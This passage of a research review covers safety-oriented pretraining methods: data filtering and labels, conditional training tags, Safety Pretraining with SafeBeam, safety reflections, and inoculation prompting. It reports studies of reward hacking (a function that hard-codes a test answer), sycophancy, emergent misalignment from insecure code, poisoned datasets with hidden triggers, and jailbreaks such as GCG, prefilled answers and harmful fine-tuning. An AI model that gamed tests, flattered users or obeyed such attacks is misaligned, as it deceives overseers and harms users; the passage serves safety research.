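F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

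The token probe reached 0.894 on educational web pages, and a similar document probe reached 0.941. The document probe had an easier task and different labels, so its higher score doesn't show that it is the better filter. When Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on the filtered data, filtering by token reduced biology ability less than filtering by document did, for the same reduction in medical ability.

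Flagged tokens can also stay in the training data. In one version of the experiment, the model could read them as context, but the training program ignored its loss on them.

### How much wrong labels matter

To find out how much accuracy matters, Rathi and Radford randomly switched some of their best classifier's labels between medical and non-medical. That classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. If *a* is its accuracy and *r* the share of labels switched, the new error rate is:

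1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

Randomly switching 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases in error made filtering much less effective, though further increases mattered less once the error rate was high. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes, so a test with random errors can't show which knowledge a real filter would miss.

A developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold and flag far more text. This catches more of the medical tokens but weakens the model's other abilities somewhat. A large enough model may still learn most of the non-medical material from the text that remains.

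They also tried coarser labels, which are easier to produce. A language model labelled whole documents or sentences, and every token, even words like "the", got the label of its document or sentence. Token probes trained on these labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens than probes trained on the detailed ones. One likely reason is that "the" appears in medical and non-medical documents alike, so treating it as medical doesn't improve a probe's predictions, whereas "catheter" appears almost only in medical documents.

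In a separate experiment, a weak classifier built on a tiny language model labelled the training data for a stronger probe. The stronger probe outperformed the weak classifier on tokens but was consistently worse on documents. The amount of data may explain the difference, since the full training set had 8.2 million labelled tokens but only 128,000 documents. The same medical terms also appear in many contexts in the token data, which can cancel out some of the weak classifier's mistakes. Each document has a single label for a whole mixture of topics, so mistakes are harder to correct. A developer with only rough labels may still be able to train a good token classifier, but should test a document classifier against careful labels before relying on it.

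### When annotators disagree

All of these scores depend on a reference label, and people don't always agree on one. The two experts who labelled pages for Mendu and colleagues reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.77 is fairly high, but both experts worked for the same company and discussed disputed pages to refine their guidelines. People with other backgrounds might have agreed less. Mendu and colleagues acknowledge that their categories leave out cultural differences, and mention that a page recommending head massages could offend readers who consider the head sacred.

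In the Bluesky study, precision was 0.937 for nudity but only 0.509 for rudeness. Some of that gap may come from the labelling system, but rudeness is also more a matter of opinion.

If a developer stores only the final label, a page that annotators disagreed about can look the same as one they all found hateful. Storing each annotator's vote would let the developer delete only the clear cases, add a warning to disputed ones, or check whether members of the group a text describes judge it differently.

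### Corpora released with their scores

Several recent corpora come with scores that let users make their own decisions about the data. The largest is *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, with 23.6 billion web documents and 24 trillion tokens. Each document has labels in 12 categories, including subject, page type and technical correctness, and can have two labels in a category if both fit. Labelling took about 90,000 hours of processor time, or roughly a week on 512 processors, but a user can now write a query for, say, rigorous chemistry pages in under 15 minutes.

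Essential AI tested such queries by training models on the data the queries returned. The medical, science and web-code data beat existing web datasets by 8.6%, 24.5% and 14.3%, while the mathematics data fell 8% short of the best alternative. The categories don't include harm, so a developer worried about hate speech would have to add their own scores.

Two corpora from 2026 have toxicity scores. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) introduces GigaVerbo-v2, a Portuguese corpus with a toxicity score and an educational score for every document. Its makers excluded 2.9 million documents with high toxicity scores, under 1% of the total, from the main collection but published them separately for research on detecting and reducing toxicity. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes GigaLekh, a Hindi corpus of 83 million documents with similar scores. A large language model labelled a sample, and smaller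 classifiers trained on those labels scored the rest.

*Polish ModernBERT* (2026) took Polish text from a public dataset that came with educational scores, kept documents scoring above 1.24, and then applied its own cleaning rules.

A score is easier to reuse if the developer also records which classifier produced it, the definition the classifier used and a short reason for the score. Published scores can help researchers find harmful documents, but they also help everyone else find them. For weapons instructions, a developer may want to keep both the score and the document private, or not keep the document at all.

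### Who should correct the data

Someone still has to decide what to do with a flagged record, and a specialist may recognise errors that an automatic rule would misread. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) asked 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers to improve a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. The training data's known faults included many zeros in place of measurements and far more patients without diabetes than with it.

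Half of the participants worked manually, choosing which measurements the model should use and setting upper and lower limits for each. The other half reviewed automatic corrections, each with an explanation of the problem and its likely effect, and chose which to apply. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model as often as they liked.

With manual control, 84% of participants improved on the model's original accuracy, compared with 67% of those using automatic corrections. Manual control took more clicks, but the change in trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some participants worried about the power manual control gave them, and one warned that incorrect changes to medical data could be too risky.

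The participants were trying to raise a visible accuracy score, and changes that raise it on one dataset can fail on new patients. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting and of experts adding their own biases. Their dataset was a small table of patient records, and nobody could go through a trillion-token corpus this way. For a corpus that large, specialists could instead review samples near the threshold and help decide where to set it.

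Bhattacharya et al. recommend combining manual and automatic corrections, having colleagues approve changes, and keeping a version history so that experts can undo them. Experts can undo a removal only if the developer has kept the original record.

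## Marking and rewriting harmful documents during pretraining

A developer can write a stored flag into the training text as a tag, or use it to pick out documents for another model to rewrite. Several research groups have tried both during pretraining.

### Conditional training

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model the probability of a text, *p*(text). Conditional training teaches it *p*(text | tag), the probability of the text given a tag that describes it. When the developer wants output, they supply the tag for the kind of text they want. Bayes' rule gives the result for a "good" tag:

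*p*(text | good) = *p*(good | text) × *p*(text) / *p*(good)

If a classifier marks every text as either good or bad, *p*(good | text) is always 1 or 0. In theory, conditional training then leads to the same output as deletion, because a perfect model given the good tag would produce the same texts, in the same proportions, as a perfect model trained only on the good texts. In practice, a model has limited data and uses the same parameters for both kinds of text, so it can also learn grammar, facts and vocabulary from the bad texts. It also remains able to produce bad texts.

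Earlier researchers had used such tags to control style and topic. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied them to pretraining, using scores that stand in for human preferences. They split documents into sentences, or into lines for code, and scored each one with an automatic rater. They put a "good" token before each sentence that passed a threshold and a "bad" token before the others. They left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved general ability. To generate text, they started with the good token, and in most tests they set the probability of both tokens to zero after that, so the model could not switch to bad text partway through.

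Tagging sentences worked much better than tagging whole documents. One likely reason is that many documents mix good and bad sentences. With a tag on each sentence, the model can learn how a decent reply follows an insult.

Korbak and colleagues compared this method with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores.

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | Put a bad token in front of it |
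| Filtering | Delete documents with a low average score and repeat the rest |
| Unlikelihood training | Lower the probability of its tokens |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiply its loss by e^(score/β), which is smaller for low scores |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Do the same, after subtracting the score the model expected |

Here β controls how strongly the score affects the weight. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three separate tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and following a style guide for Python code.

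The average toxicity of the generated text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on Python style. But on personal information and Python style, it reduced general ability more than any other method. The two regression methods improved little and also reduced ability. Unlikelihood training cut toxicity sharply, but the resulting model was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. Conditional training slightly beat ordinary pretraining on that test. It did less well on programming problems. Only filtering came close to ordinary pretraining on those, and only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

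The same rater labelled the training data and scored the results, so part of the improvement may be agreement with the rater. An insult the rater misses would carry a good token in training and count as harmless in the test.

Korbak and colleagues tested the models by having another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output, building on the most effective prompts over ten rounds. The best prompts drew answers with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditionally trained one. Scores for every method were still rising after ten rounds, so more rounds would probably have provoked worse output.

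Korbak and colleagues also tested whether a developer could add the tags late. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with tagging throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with tagging in only the last half of the data, and 0.0023 with tagging in only the last tenth. Part of the gap may come from the switch itself, because introducing new tokens made the models worse for about the first 100 million tokens. Tagging all the data may be unnecessary. They mention that the developers of PaLM 2, a Google model, later got good results on toxicity by tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data.

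### Tags that mark useful sources

A tag can also help a model learn more from good text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer. Because they had created all the facts, they could estimate how much a model had stored:

capacity ratio = bits of knowledge stored / number of parameters

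Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. They then trained models on a mixture in which only one eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, with each fact still appearing 100 times. The rest were junk biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared in training. The number of bits per parameter stored about the useful facts fell by up to a factor of 20. Longer training helped, but even when each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, this number was still 1.3 times lower than with 100 appearances and no junk.

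Adding one special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. When each fact appeared 300 times, the loss disappeared. The model had no instructions about what the token meant, but it could learn which facts were worth storing because facts that followed the token recurred during training and facts without it almost never did.

The damage depended on the kind of junk. When the seven eighths consisted of many variations on the biographies of just 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as before. The harmful junk, such as the serial numbers of random products, took up the model's capacity and never repeated.

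Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting the name of the website in front of every page, so that a model can learn for itself which sites are reliable. The benefit may be smaller on real web text than in their experiment, because their useful and useless biographies looked alike, while an encyclopaedia article and a spam page already differ in style. The junk in their experiment was also useless rather than harmful. Still, the result suggests that developers could use tags to identify sources as well as to give warnings. A developer could mark the 1912 pamphlet with its archive and year, and the model could learn to associate the pamphlet's claims with sources of that kind.

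### How Safety Pretraining works

Maini and colleagues combined tags with several kinds of rewritten text, using 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. They treated documents differently depending on their harm scores, which ranged from 0 to 5.

Documents with a score of 0 stayed as they were. The language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrote those with scores of 1 to 3, using one of several sets of instructions, chosen at random, for formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script or a conversation between friends. In every format, the model had to keep the main ideas, explain why a sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. The resulting collection has about 100 billion tokens.

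Maini and colleagues turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, in which a user makes a request based on the harmful content and an assistant politely declines, explains the problem and, where possible, suggests an alternative. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher" to vary the dialogues. The language model then rewrote these dialogues as what they call moral education texts, which present the same lesson in the style of an article on an educational website, so that a model is also trained on the principle outside conversations.

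Maini and colleagues put the original unsafe passages back into the training data with a warning token inserted at random points. They tried insertion rates of 3%, 5% and 10% of the passage's length, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. The token never appears in safe text, so it signals unsafe content.

To use that signal, they wrote a decoding algorithm called SafeBeam. Ordinary beam search builds an answer by tracking several partial answers at once and keeping the most probable ones. SafeBeam adds a check to each step:

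1. Extend every partial answer with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, compute *p*(warning token | answer so far), the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the most probable answers and repeat.

SafeBeam thus uses the model's prediction of the tag to detect harm. It only compares candidates with each other, removing half of them at each step whether they are all harmless or all harmful. If every candidate is leading towards a harmful answer, SafeBeam can only choose the least suspicious one.

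### Results after harmless fine-tuning

The models differed little immediately after safety training, so Maini and colleagues made their main comparison after further training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This test is realistic because many companies fine-tune models for their own purposes without meaning to affect safety.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
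|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% |
| Documents with a score of 0 only | 43.8% |
| Score 0 and rewritten texts | 33.6% |
| The same with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same with moral education texts | 20.0% |
| The same with warning tokens | about 8% |

Training on only the safest documents gave a worse result than training on everything. Maini and colleagues argue that this is because the model had never seen unsafe patterns and so had not learned how to respond to them. This resembles the finding that models trained on toxic text can be easier to correct.

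But most of the table doesn't compare keeping harmful documents with deleting them. The models in the second to fifth rows never saw the original unsafe documents. Their attack success rate fell because they trained on additional synthetic text, including refusal dialogues that closely resemble the test, where the model should decline a harmful request. A developer could delete every flagged document, write refusal dialogues from scratch, and perhaps get much of the same benefit. Testing this would require a model trained on the score-0 documents plus refusals and moral lessons that don't draw on the deleted material. The original documents returned only when the warning tokens were added, and SafeBeam also uses those tokens.

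Maini and colleagues also tested whether introducing the tags during fine-tuning is enough. After the same mathematics fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model with tags in pretraining, and about 30% of the time against a model with standard pretraining for which the tags were introduced only in instruction tuning. They conclude that the association has to form early to last. But if "standard pretraining" means raw web data here, as it does elsewhere in their paper, the second model also lacked the rewritten texts, refusals and moral lessons. Compared with the matching models without tags in the table, late tags lowered the rate by about 9 percentage points (from 38.8%) and early tags by about 12 (from 20.0%). In that case, timing would account for only a small part of the difference between 8% and 30%.

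General ability hardly changed. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% with raw data and 42.9% with all of the rewritten and synthetic texts, although accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7%.

It is less clear whether the method makes models refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction, but later report no such effect on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, where the safety-pretrained model was if anything more helpful. The two statements may refer to different versions of the model or different ways of decoding, since SafeBeam could easily produce more refusals than ordinary sampling. Anyone who adopts the method should measure over-refusal with the decoding they plan to use, and repeat the main tests on a larger model because 1.7 billion parameters is tiny by current standards.

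### When to introduce the changes

Maini and colleagues used the rewritten and tagged data from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether a later start works better. They trained models of the same size with the same training budget, starting each on safe documents only. They added the rewritten texts, refusals and tags immediately, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

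The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After mathematics fine-tuning, starting after 20% was best. Training on safe documents throughout gave the least safe model straight after pretraining, consistent with the earlier result. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best at all three stages.

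The results differed again for adversarial attacks. Sam and colleagues used GCG, which automatically searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. With SafeBeam, models that started after 20% or 60% of pretraining resisted the attack much better than those that started immediately or never. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference. A developer who uses SafeBeam therefore has to choose between the best protection against plain harmful requests and the best protection against this attack.

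Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge first, which gives the safety lessons a stable base. SafeBeam, however, needs an accurate link between the tag and harmful text, and more training strengthens that link. They tested the second idea with linear probes on the final layer, which separated safe from unsafe text best in the model that had seen tags from the start.

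However, an earlier start also means more synthetic text in total. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that more intervention data didn't consistently make the models safer. That is true for ordinary sampling, where the middle starting points did best. But the earliest start did best on the probes and with SafeBeam on plain requests, so the amount of tagged text could fully explain those results. An experiment that fixed the number of tagged and rewritten tokens and varied only their position would show whether timing itself matters.

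The error ranges for ordinary sampling come from generating the answers five times, so they don't measure variation between pretraining runs. There seems to have been only one run for each starting point, and two runs with the same data can differ somewhat, so the results are weak evidence for choosing between 20% and 60%.

An early start did not obviously reduce the model's ability. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% with an immediate start, 36.7% with a start at 20%, 35.6% with a start at 60% and 36.1% with safe documents only. The widest gap was on trivia questions, where accuracy was 12.7% with an immediate start and 6.0% with safe documents only, perhaps because the rewritten texts preserve facts from the documents they replace. On harmless requests, an early start led to slightly fewer refusals with ordinary sampling and slightly more with SafeBeam, though the answers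 the model did give with SafeBeam were more often helpful.

### Judging each passage after it ends

The position of a tag affects what the model learns from it. If the tag comes before a sentence, the model learns *p*(text | tag), which lets the developer steer its output. If the tag comes after the sentence, the model learns *p*(tag | text), a judgement on what it has just read or written. Safety Pretraining places its tokens randomly, so a token can come before the harmful part of a passage as easily as after it, and the model learns a loose mixture of the two. Token inoculation, a related method, instead uses a special token to confine what the model learns from harmful text.

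*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safety Reflection Pretraining, which puts the judgement after the text. The researchers split each document at sentence boundaries into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier with 0.6 billion parameters labels each passage either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence, and they insert this verdict straight after the passage. After an unsafe verdict they also add an end-of-text token, so that the model learns to stop there. The fine-tuning data has the same format, with a verdict on the user's request at the start of every answer and further verdicts as the answer goes on.

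The reason for doing this is that harmless documents can teach a model to do harm. To show this, Li, Tang and colleagues built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. Some sentences go from a drug to its effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", which a patient may need to know. Others go from an effect to a drug that causes it. Only this second kind counts as harmful, and only when the effect is dangerous, because it then tells people how to hurt someone.

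Models of 135 million parameters were trained on different versions of the data. The filtered version left out the harmful sentences, but a model trained on it could still learn that drug B leads to heart failure, and could learn from harmless examples how to name a drug given its effect. By combining the two, it could name a drug that causes heart failure. When an attacker wrote the first word or so of the answer, the filtered model complied with 30.6% of harmful requests. After harmless fine-tuning, it complied with 43.2%.

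Rewriting did worse, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. The rewritten sentences described the effect as dangerous, but they apparently still revealed the connection. Deleting every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Adding reflections to the filtered data gave rates of 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on safe questions.

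This is a strong argument against relying on filtering or rewriting alone when harmless facts combine into harmful ones. However, the world is very simple, and the rewriting used a fixed template. In real chemistry or biology, going from harmless facts to a working weapon takes many steps, and a model may not be able to complete them without the deleted material.

For a more realistic test, Li, Tang and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared their method with ordinary pretraining and with the published model from Safety Pretraining. All three models refused nearly all direct harmful requests. The model trained with reflections did best against GCG and against attacks in which the attacker wrote the beginning of the answer. In the second kind of attack, the model still judged the passage it wrote after the harmful opening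 and could stop there.

The differences were largest when an attacker fine-tuned the models on harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose above 75% for both comparison models and stayed above 60% for the Safety Pretraining model even with SafeBeam, but it was 7% with reflections.

That figure depends on the company that runs the model keeping control of it. Li, Tang and colleagues assumed that the attacker works through the company's fine-tuning service. The company can then mix a few of its own safety examples (they used about 30) into the attacker's data, and it can begin every answer with the token that opens a reflection. All three models had the safety examples, but only the model with reflections had the token. Removing both protections raised that model's attack success rate from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.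 Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out both protections, so reflections offer little defence against a determined attacker who has done so.

Li, Tang and colleagues also separated the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning by training a model that saw reflections only in fine-tuning. It recognised 80.4% of unsafe answers, compared with 91.2% for the model that had seen reflections in pretraining as well, though its precision was slightly higher (97.8% against 94.9%). Under harmful fine-tuning it quickly stopped reflecting, while the other model continued for longer.

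This comparison is better evidence for starting in pretraining than the one between 8% and 30%, because both of its models had reflections in their fine-tuning data. The advantage persisted in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, though the gap in recognising unsafe answers was smaller in larger models. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models might need reflections only later in pretraining, which would make the method cheaper.

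### What a rewriter can distort or leave out

A wrong tag does limited damage because it leaves the original words in place, but a rewriter replaces those words, so the model learns the rewriter's mistakes.

Maini and colleagues first asked for a summary of the main points without explicit details, but the results often skipped critical information. Their second set of instructions asked for an educational rephrasing with a disclaimer. The resulting texts gave more context but were sometimes long-winded and still missed key points. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud to young students worked best. The researchers also showed some of the rewritten texts to GPT-4o, a stronger model, and asked it what was missing and how to improve the instructions.

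Even the teacher version contains conflicting demands. The rewriter must keep every idea, but it should use its discretion to filter out harmful content. Every sentence also has to be safe on its own, so the rewriter can't quote a racist claim in one sentence and refute it in the next.

The rewritten texts also share a narrow style. Nearly all the published instructions specify an audience of children, mostly middle school students, and several require an uplifting or reassuring ending. A model that learns about lynching, fraud and terrorism mainly from such texts could also learn to answer adults as if they were children. The standard tests wouldn't detect this, because they mostly check whether the model picks or produces the right answer.

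Scoring errors can lead to errors in the rewritten text. The final scorer that Maini and colleagues used gave too many harmless documents a score above 0. The rewriter is instructed to explain why the topic of such a document is sensitive, and may invent a reason. Tagging the document instead would at worst add a misplaced warning.

Little of the original may survive when the highest-scoring documents are rewritten. The scoring guide gives 4 points to a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government, so a document like this would become a dialogue in which an assistant refuses a request. The model would learn that the subject is off limits, but not what the writer was angry about. The 1912 pamphlet would probably also score 4 or 5, since it uses hateful language and demands action against a group. The model would then get the pamphlet's arguments only from the tagged original,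 because the refusal dialogue need not repeat them. The moral education texts are even further removed from the pamphlet, because the language model writes them from the dialogue alone.

Rewriting can also preserve too much. Instructions to keep as much information as possible make sense for history, but not for a weapons manual.

The test results give only indirect evidence of how much gets lost. When Maini and colleagues added rewritten texts to the score-0 documents, average accuracy rose from 42.7% to 43.5%, while accuracy on trivia questions fell from 34.6% to 33.0%. Both differences are small, and none of the tests covers the documents that the rewriter changed.

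A more direct check would be to write questions about a sample of the original documents and see whether someone can answer them from the rewritten versions alone. Claims that appear only in the rewritten versions would need checking too. Nobody can do this by hand for 100 billion tokens. It would be more manageable if the developer rewrote only the examples that data attribution had linked to an unwanted behaviour.

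## Training on flawed examples under a prompt that asks for the flaw

A fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with an answer. A developer who finds a flawed answer can leave it unchanged and rewrite the prompt to ask for the flaw. This technique, called inoculation prompting, came partly from research on how training on a narrow set of bad answers can change a model's behaviour elsewhere.

### Emergent misalignment

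Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The training data contained only programming tasks, but the models became more likely to promote anti-human views when asked about other things.

Other narrow datasets have the same effect. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on reckless financial advice and then asked it 48 general questions. A judge model rated 3.3% of its coherent answers as harmful before training and 81.0% after. The 81.0% figure covers only about 440 of the 1,200 answers from each trained model, because the rest failed the coherence check.

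Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found some misalignment in GPT-4.1 even after training it on harmless answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model detects signs of ill intent in such data, and that training then shifts it broadly away from its usual helpful character.

### Asking for the flaw during training

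Tan and colleagues were testing their remedy when they learned that Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) were working on the same idea. The two groups agreed on a name and published their versions in the same month.

Wichers and colleagues used short Python exercises, each with one visible test. Suppose an exercise asks for a function that sums the squares of the numbers in a list, and the visible test expects 14 for the list 1, 2, 3. A flawed answer is a function whose only line is `return 14`, which passes the test but gives the wrong result for almost every other list.

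In ordinary fine-tuning on flawed examples, the prompt only describes the exercise, and the model learns to answer such prompts with hard-coded numbers. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that the code should "only work on the provided test case, and fail on all other inputs". The answer and the loss calculation stay the same. The developer leaves out the instruction when the model is in use, and can also add a request for a general solution.

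Conditional training also puts a tag in front of flawed text, but it needs a label for every example, and the model has to learn what the tag means. An inoculation prompt can go in front of every example in a dataset, flawed or not, and most models already understand it, but the developer has to know what the flaw is to write the prompt.

### Why the prompt leaves less to learn

Suppose that, after the word `return`, the model gives "14" a probability of 0.02 when the prompt only describes the exercise, and 0.9 when the prompt also asks for the cheat. The loss on that token is about 3.9 without the request and 0.1 with it. The gradient also shrinks because the push on the token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.98 to 0.1. Training with the request therefore changes the parameters much less and puts less pressure on the model to develop a general habit of cheating.

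Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express this as a difference in log-probability:

log π₀(*y* | *x*, *P*) − log π₀(*y* | *x*) ≈ λ × log *c*(*x*, *y*)

Here π₀ is the model before training, *x* the original prompt, *y* the answer and *P* the added request. A classifier's score *c* measures how strongly the answer shows the flaw, and λ is the strength of the request. The left side is how much more likely the request makes the answer. The formula holds if the request raises each answer's probability according to how strongly it shows the flaw.

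They combine this with a standard result about training on a reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the reward favours several independent qualities, the best model π* satisfies:

log π*(*y* | *x*) = log π₀(*y* | *x*) + (1/β) × (log *c*₁ + log *c*₂ + …) + constant

Each *c* scores one quality, such as helpfulness, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the data reward a flaw by accident, log *c* for that flaw is one of the terms in the brackets. Starting from the prompted model supplies part of that term in advance, so training only has to add:

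(1/β − λ) × log *c*

If the request brings out the flaw as strongly as training rewards it, the model has nothing left to learn about the flaw, and what it learns about the other qualities is unchanged. A stronger request brings out more of the flaw than training rewards, so training would push the model away from it. This assumes that training aims for the same final behaviour with or without the request, and that what the model learns under the request carries over when the request is removed.

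Tan and colleagues tested the idea with an invented association. They trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt (an instruction given before the conversation) was "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it, with the same prompt, on answers in Spanish written in capital letters. Under a neutral prompt, the resulting model wrote in capitals but not in Spanish. The name had this effect only because the model had learned to associate Bob with Spanish. A similar test with "Alice", whom they had associated with capital letters, worked less well.

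### Four kinds of flawed data

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. They repeated nearly all of the training runs at least five times.

| Model | Task | Flaw in the training data | Result with the better prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Python exercises | Every answer passes only the visible test | More correct programs than before training |
| Llama 3 8B | Scoring restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 | Reviews that mention ambiance always score 3 or 4, and others never do | Most of the lost accuracy regained |
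| Gemma 2B | Greatest common divisors | The user is always right, and the answer always agrees | Less agreement with wrong answers, slightly worse results on the task |
| Qwen 2 7B | Replies to Reddit posts | Persuasive replies are also toxic | Less harassment, slightly more persuasive replies |

The Python result is striking because the training data contained no correct programs. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned to follow instructions and write proper code syntax from the cheating answers. The Qwen model was a base model, so it had a lot to learn about both. Mixtral had already been through instruction training, and the number of correct programs it wrote rose only slightly.

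The restaurant reviews contain a misleading correlation that a developer could not easily fix by deleting individual reviews. The inoculation prompt stated that reviews in the ambiance category have higher scores. Stating the pattern as a fact worked better than telling the model to give those reviews higher scores.

Small changes in a prompt's wording could matter a lot. In the mathematics task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes.

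Wichers and colleagues also trained on unchanged prompts and added a warning against the flaw only when the model was used, but inoculation generally worked better. They found no significant loss of performance on the tasks when they used inoculation prompts with clean data, although the model trained on clean Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

### Keeping a narrow skill without the broad misalignment

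Tan and colleagues first showed that the method could separate two traits that always occur together in the training data. They rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish, all in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that prompt, the model answered general questions in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

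The emergent misalignment experiments trained models on insecure code, answers that exploit the way they are graded, and odd tastes in art and music. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment on all three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, perhaps because the prompt described ill intent in general. This result might suit a developer who wants a model to help with security research, but anyone who wants secure code would need a prompt that specifically mentions insecure code.

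The meaning of the prompt mattered here too. A prompt about code with subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors did not.

Tan and colleagues also simulated a poisoned dataset of 6,000 insecure programs with a secret trigger in the prompt and 6,000 secure programs without it. Ordinary training produced a model that gave misaligned answers whenever the trigger appeared. An inoculation prompt prevented most of this by describing an assistant that is evil only when "an unusual token" is present. The same prompt went in front of every example, so the developer would need to suspect a trigger but wouldn't need to know what it was or which examples contained it.

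These results also help explain an earlier finding that training on insecure code causes much less misalignment when the user requests the code for teaching purposes. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on such examples behave much like inoculated ones. An educational context may protect a model in the same way as a request for the flaw, because the prompt already explains why the answer is insecure.

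### Choosing a prompt

Wichers and colleagues give a simple formula for predicting how well a prompt will work:

change in the flaw under ordinary prompts = *k* × (level that training aims for − level that the request produces before training)

The number *k* is the share of what the model learns under the request that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the data push a model towards cheating on 90% of exercises, and *k* is 1. If the request already makes the untrained model cheat on 80% of them, cheating under ordinary prompts should rise by 10 percentage points. If the request makes it cheat on only 20%, the rise should be 70 points.

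A developer can therefore try many prompts on the model before training and pick the one that brings out the flaw most strongly, without a training run for each. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the flaw before training and how well it worked in training ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In the mathematics task, prompts that brought out no extra sycophancy before training never worked, but some that brought out a lot also failed.

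In the fifth case, the untrained Qwen 2 base model never cheated under any of the requests, so the measure couldn't rank them. Yet all of these prompts worked to some extent. This is a problem for the simple explanation, because a request that doesn't change the model's behaviour should leave the whole flaw to be learned. The requests may have made cheating more likely, but still too rare to appear in the sampled answers. The model could also have learned early in training to connect the request with cheating, which would have left less to learn about cheating in general.

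The request should also not stop the model from learning wanted traits. In a further test, Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers and inoculated against brevity. The model kept nearly all of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, because asking it for playful answers had already made its answers more empathetic.

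### The flaw remains available

Inoculation leaves the model able to show the flaw. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined, it increased compliance with prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour. One of the two, a Qwen 2.5 model, also became more likely to comply with other harmful requests. The model trained on Reddit replies, however, was less abusive than its uninoculated counterpart when asked to be mean.

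Inoculation is therefore unsuitable for hazardous knowledge, since a user can get it by asking. It is better suited to bad habits that few users would request.

The flaw can return under a prompt that doesn't ask for it. Tan and colleagues report that models inoculated against misalignment from training on insecure code became misaligned again under a system prompt about the security of their code. Their paper gives the prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. The second would be more worrying, because a developer might well include it as a precaution.

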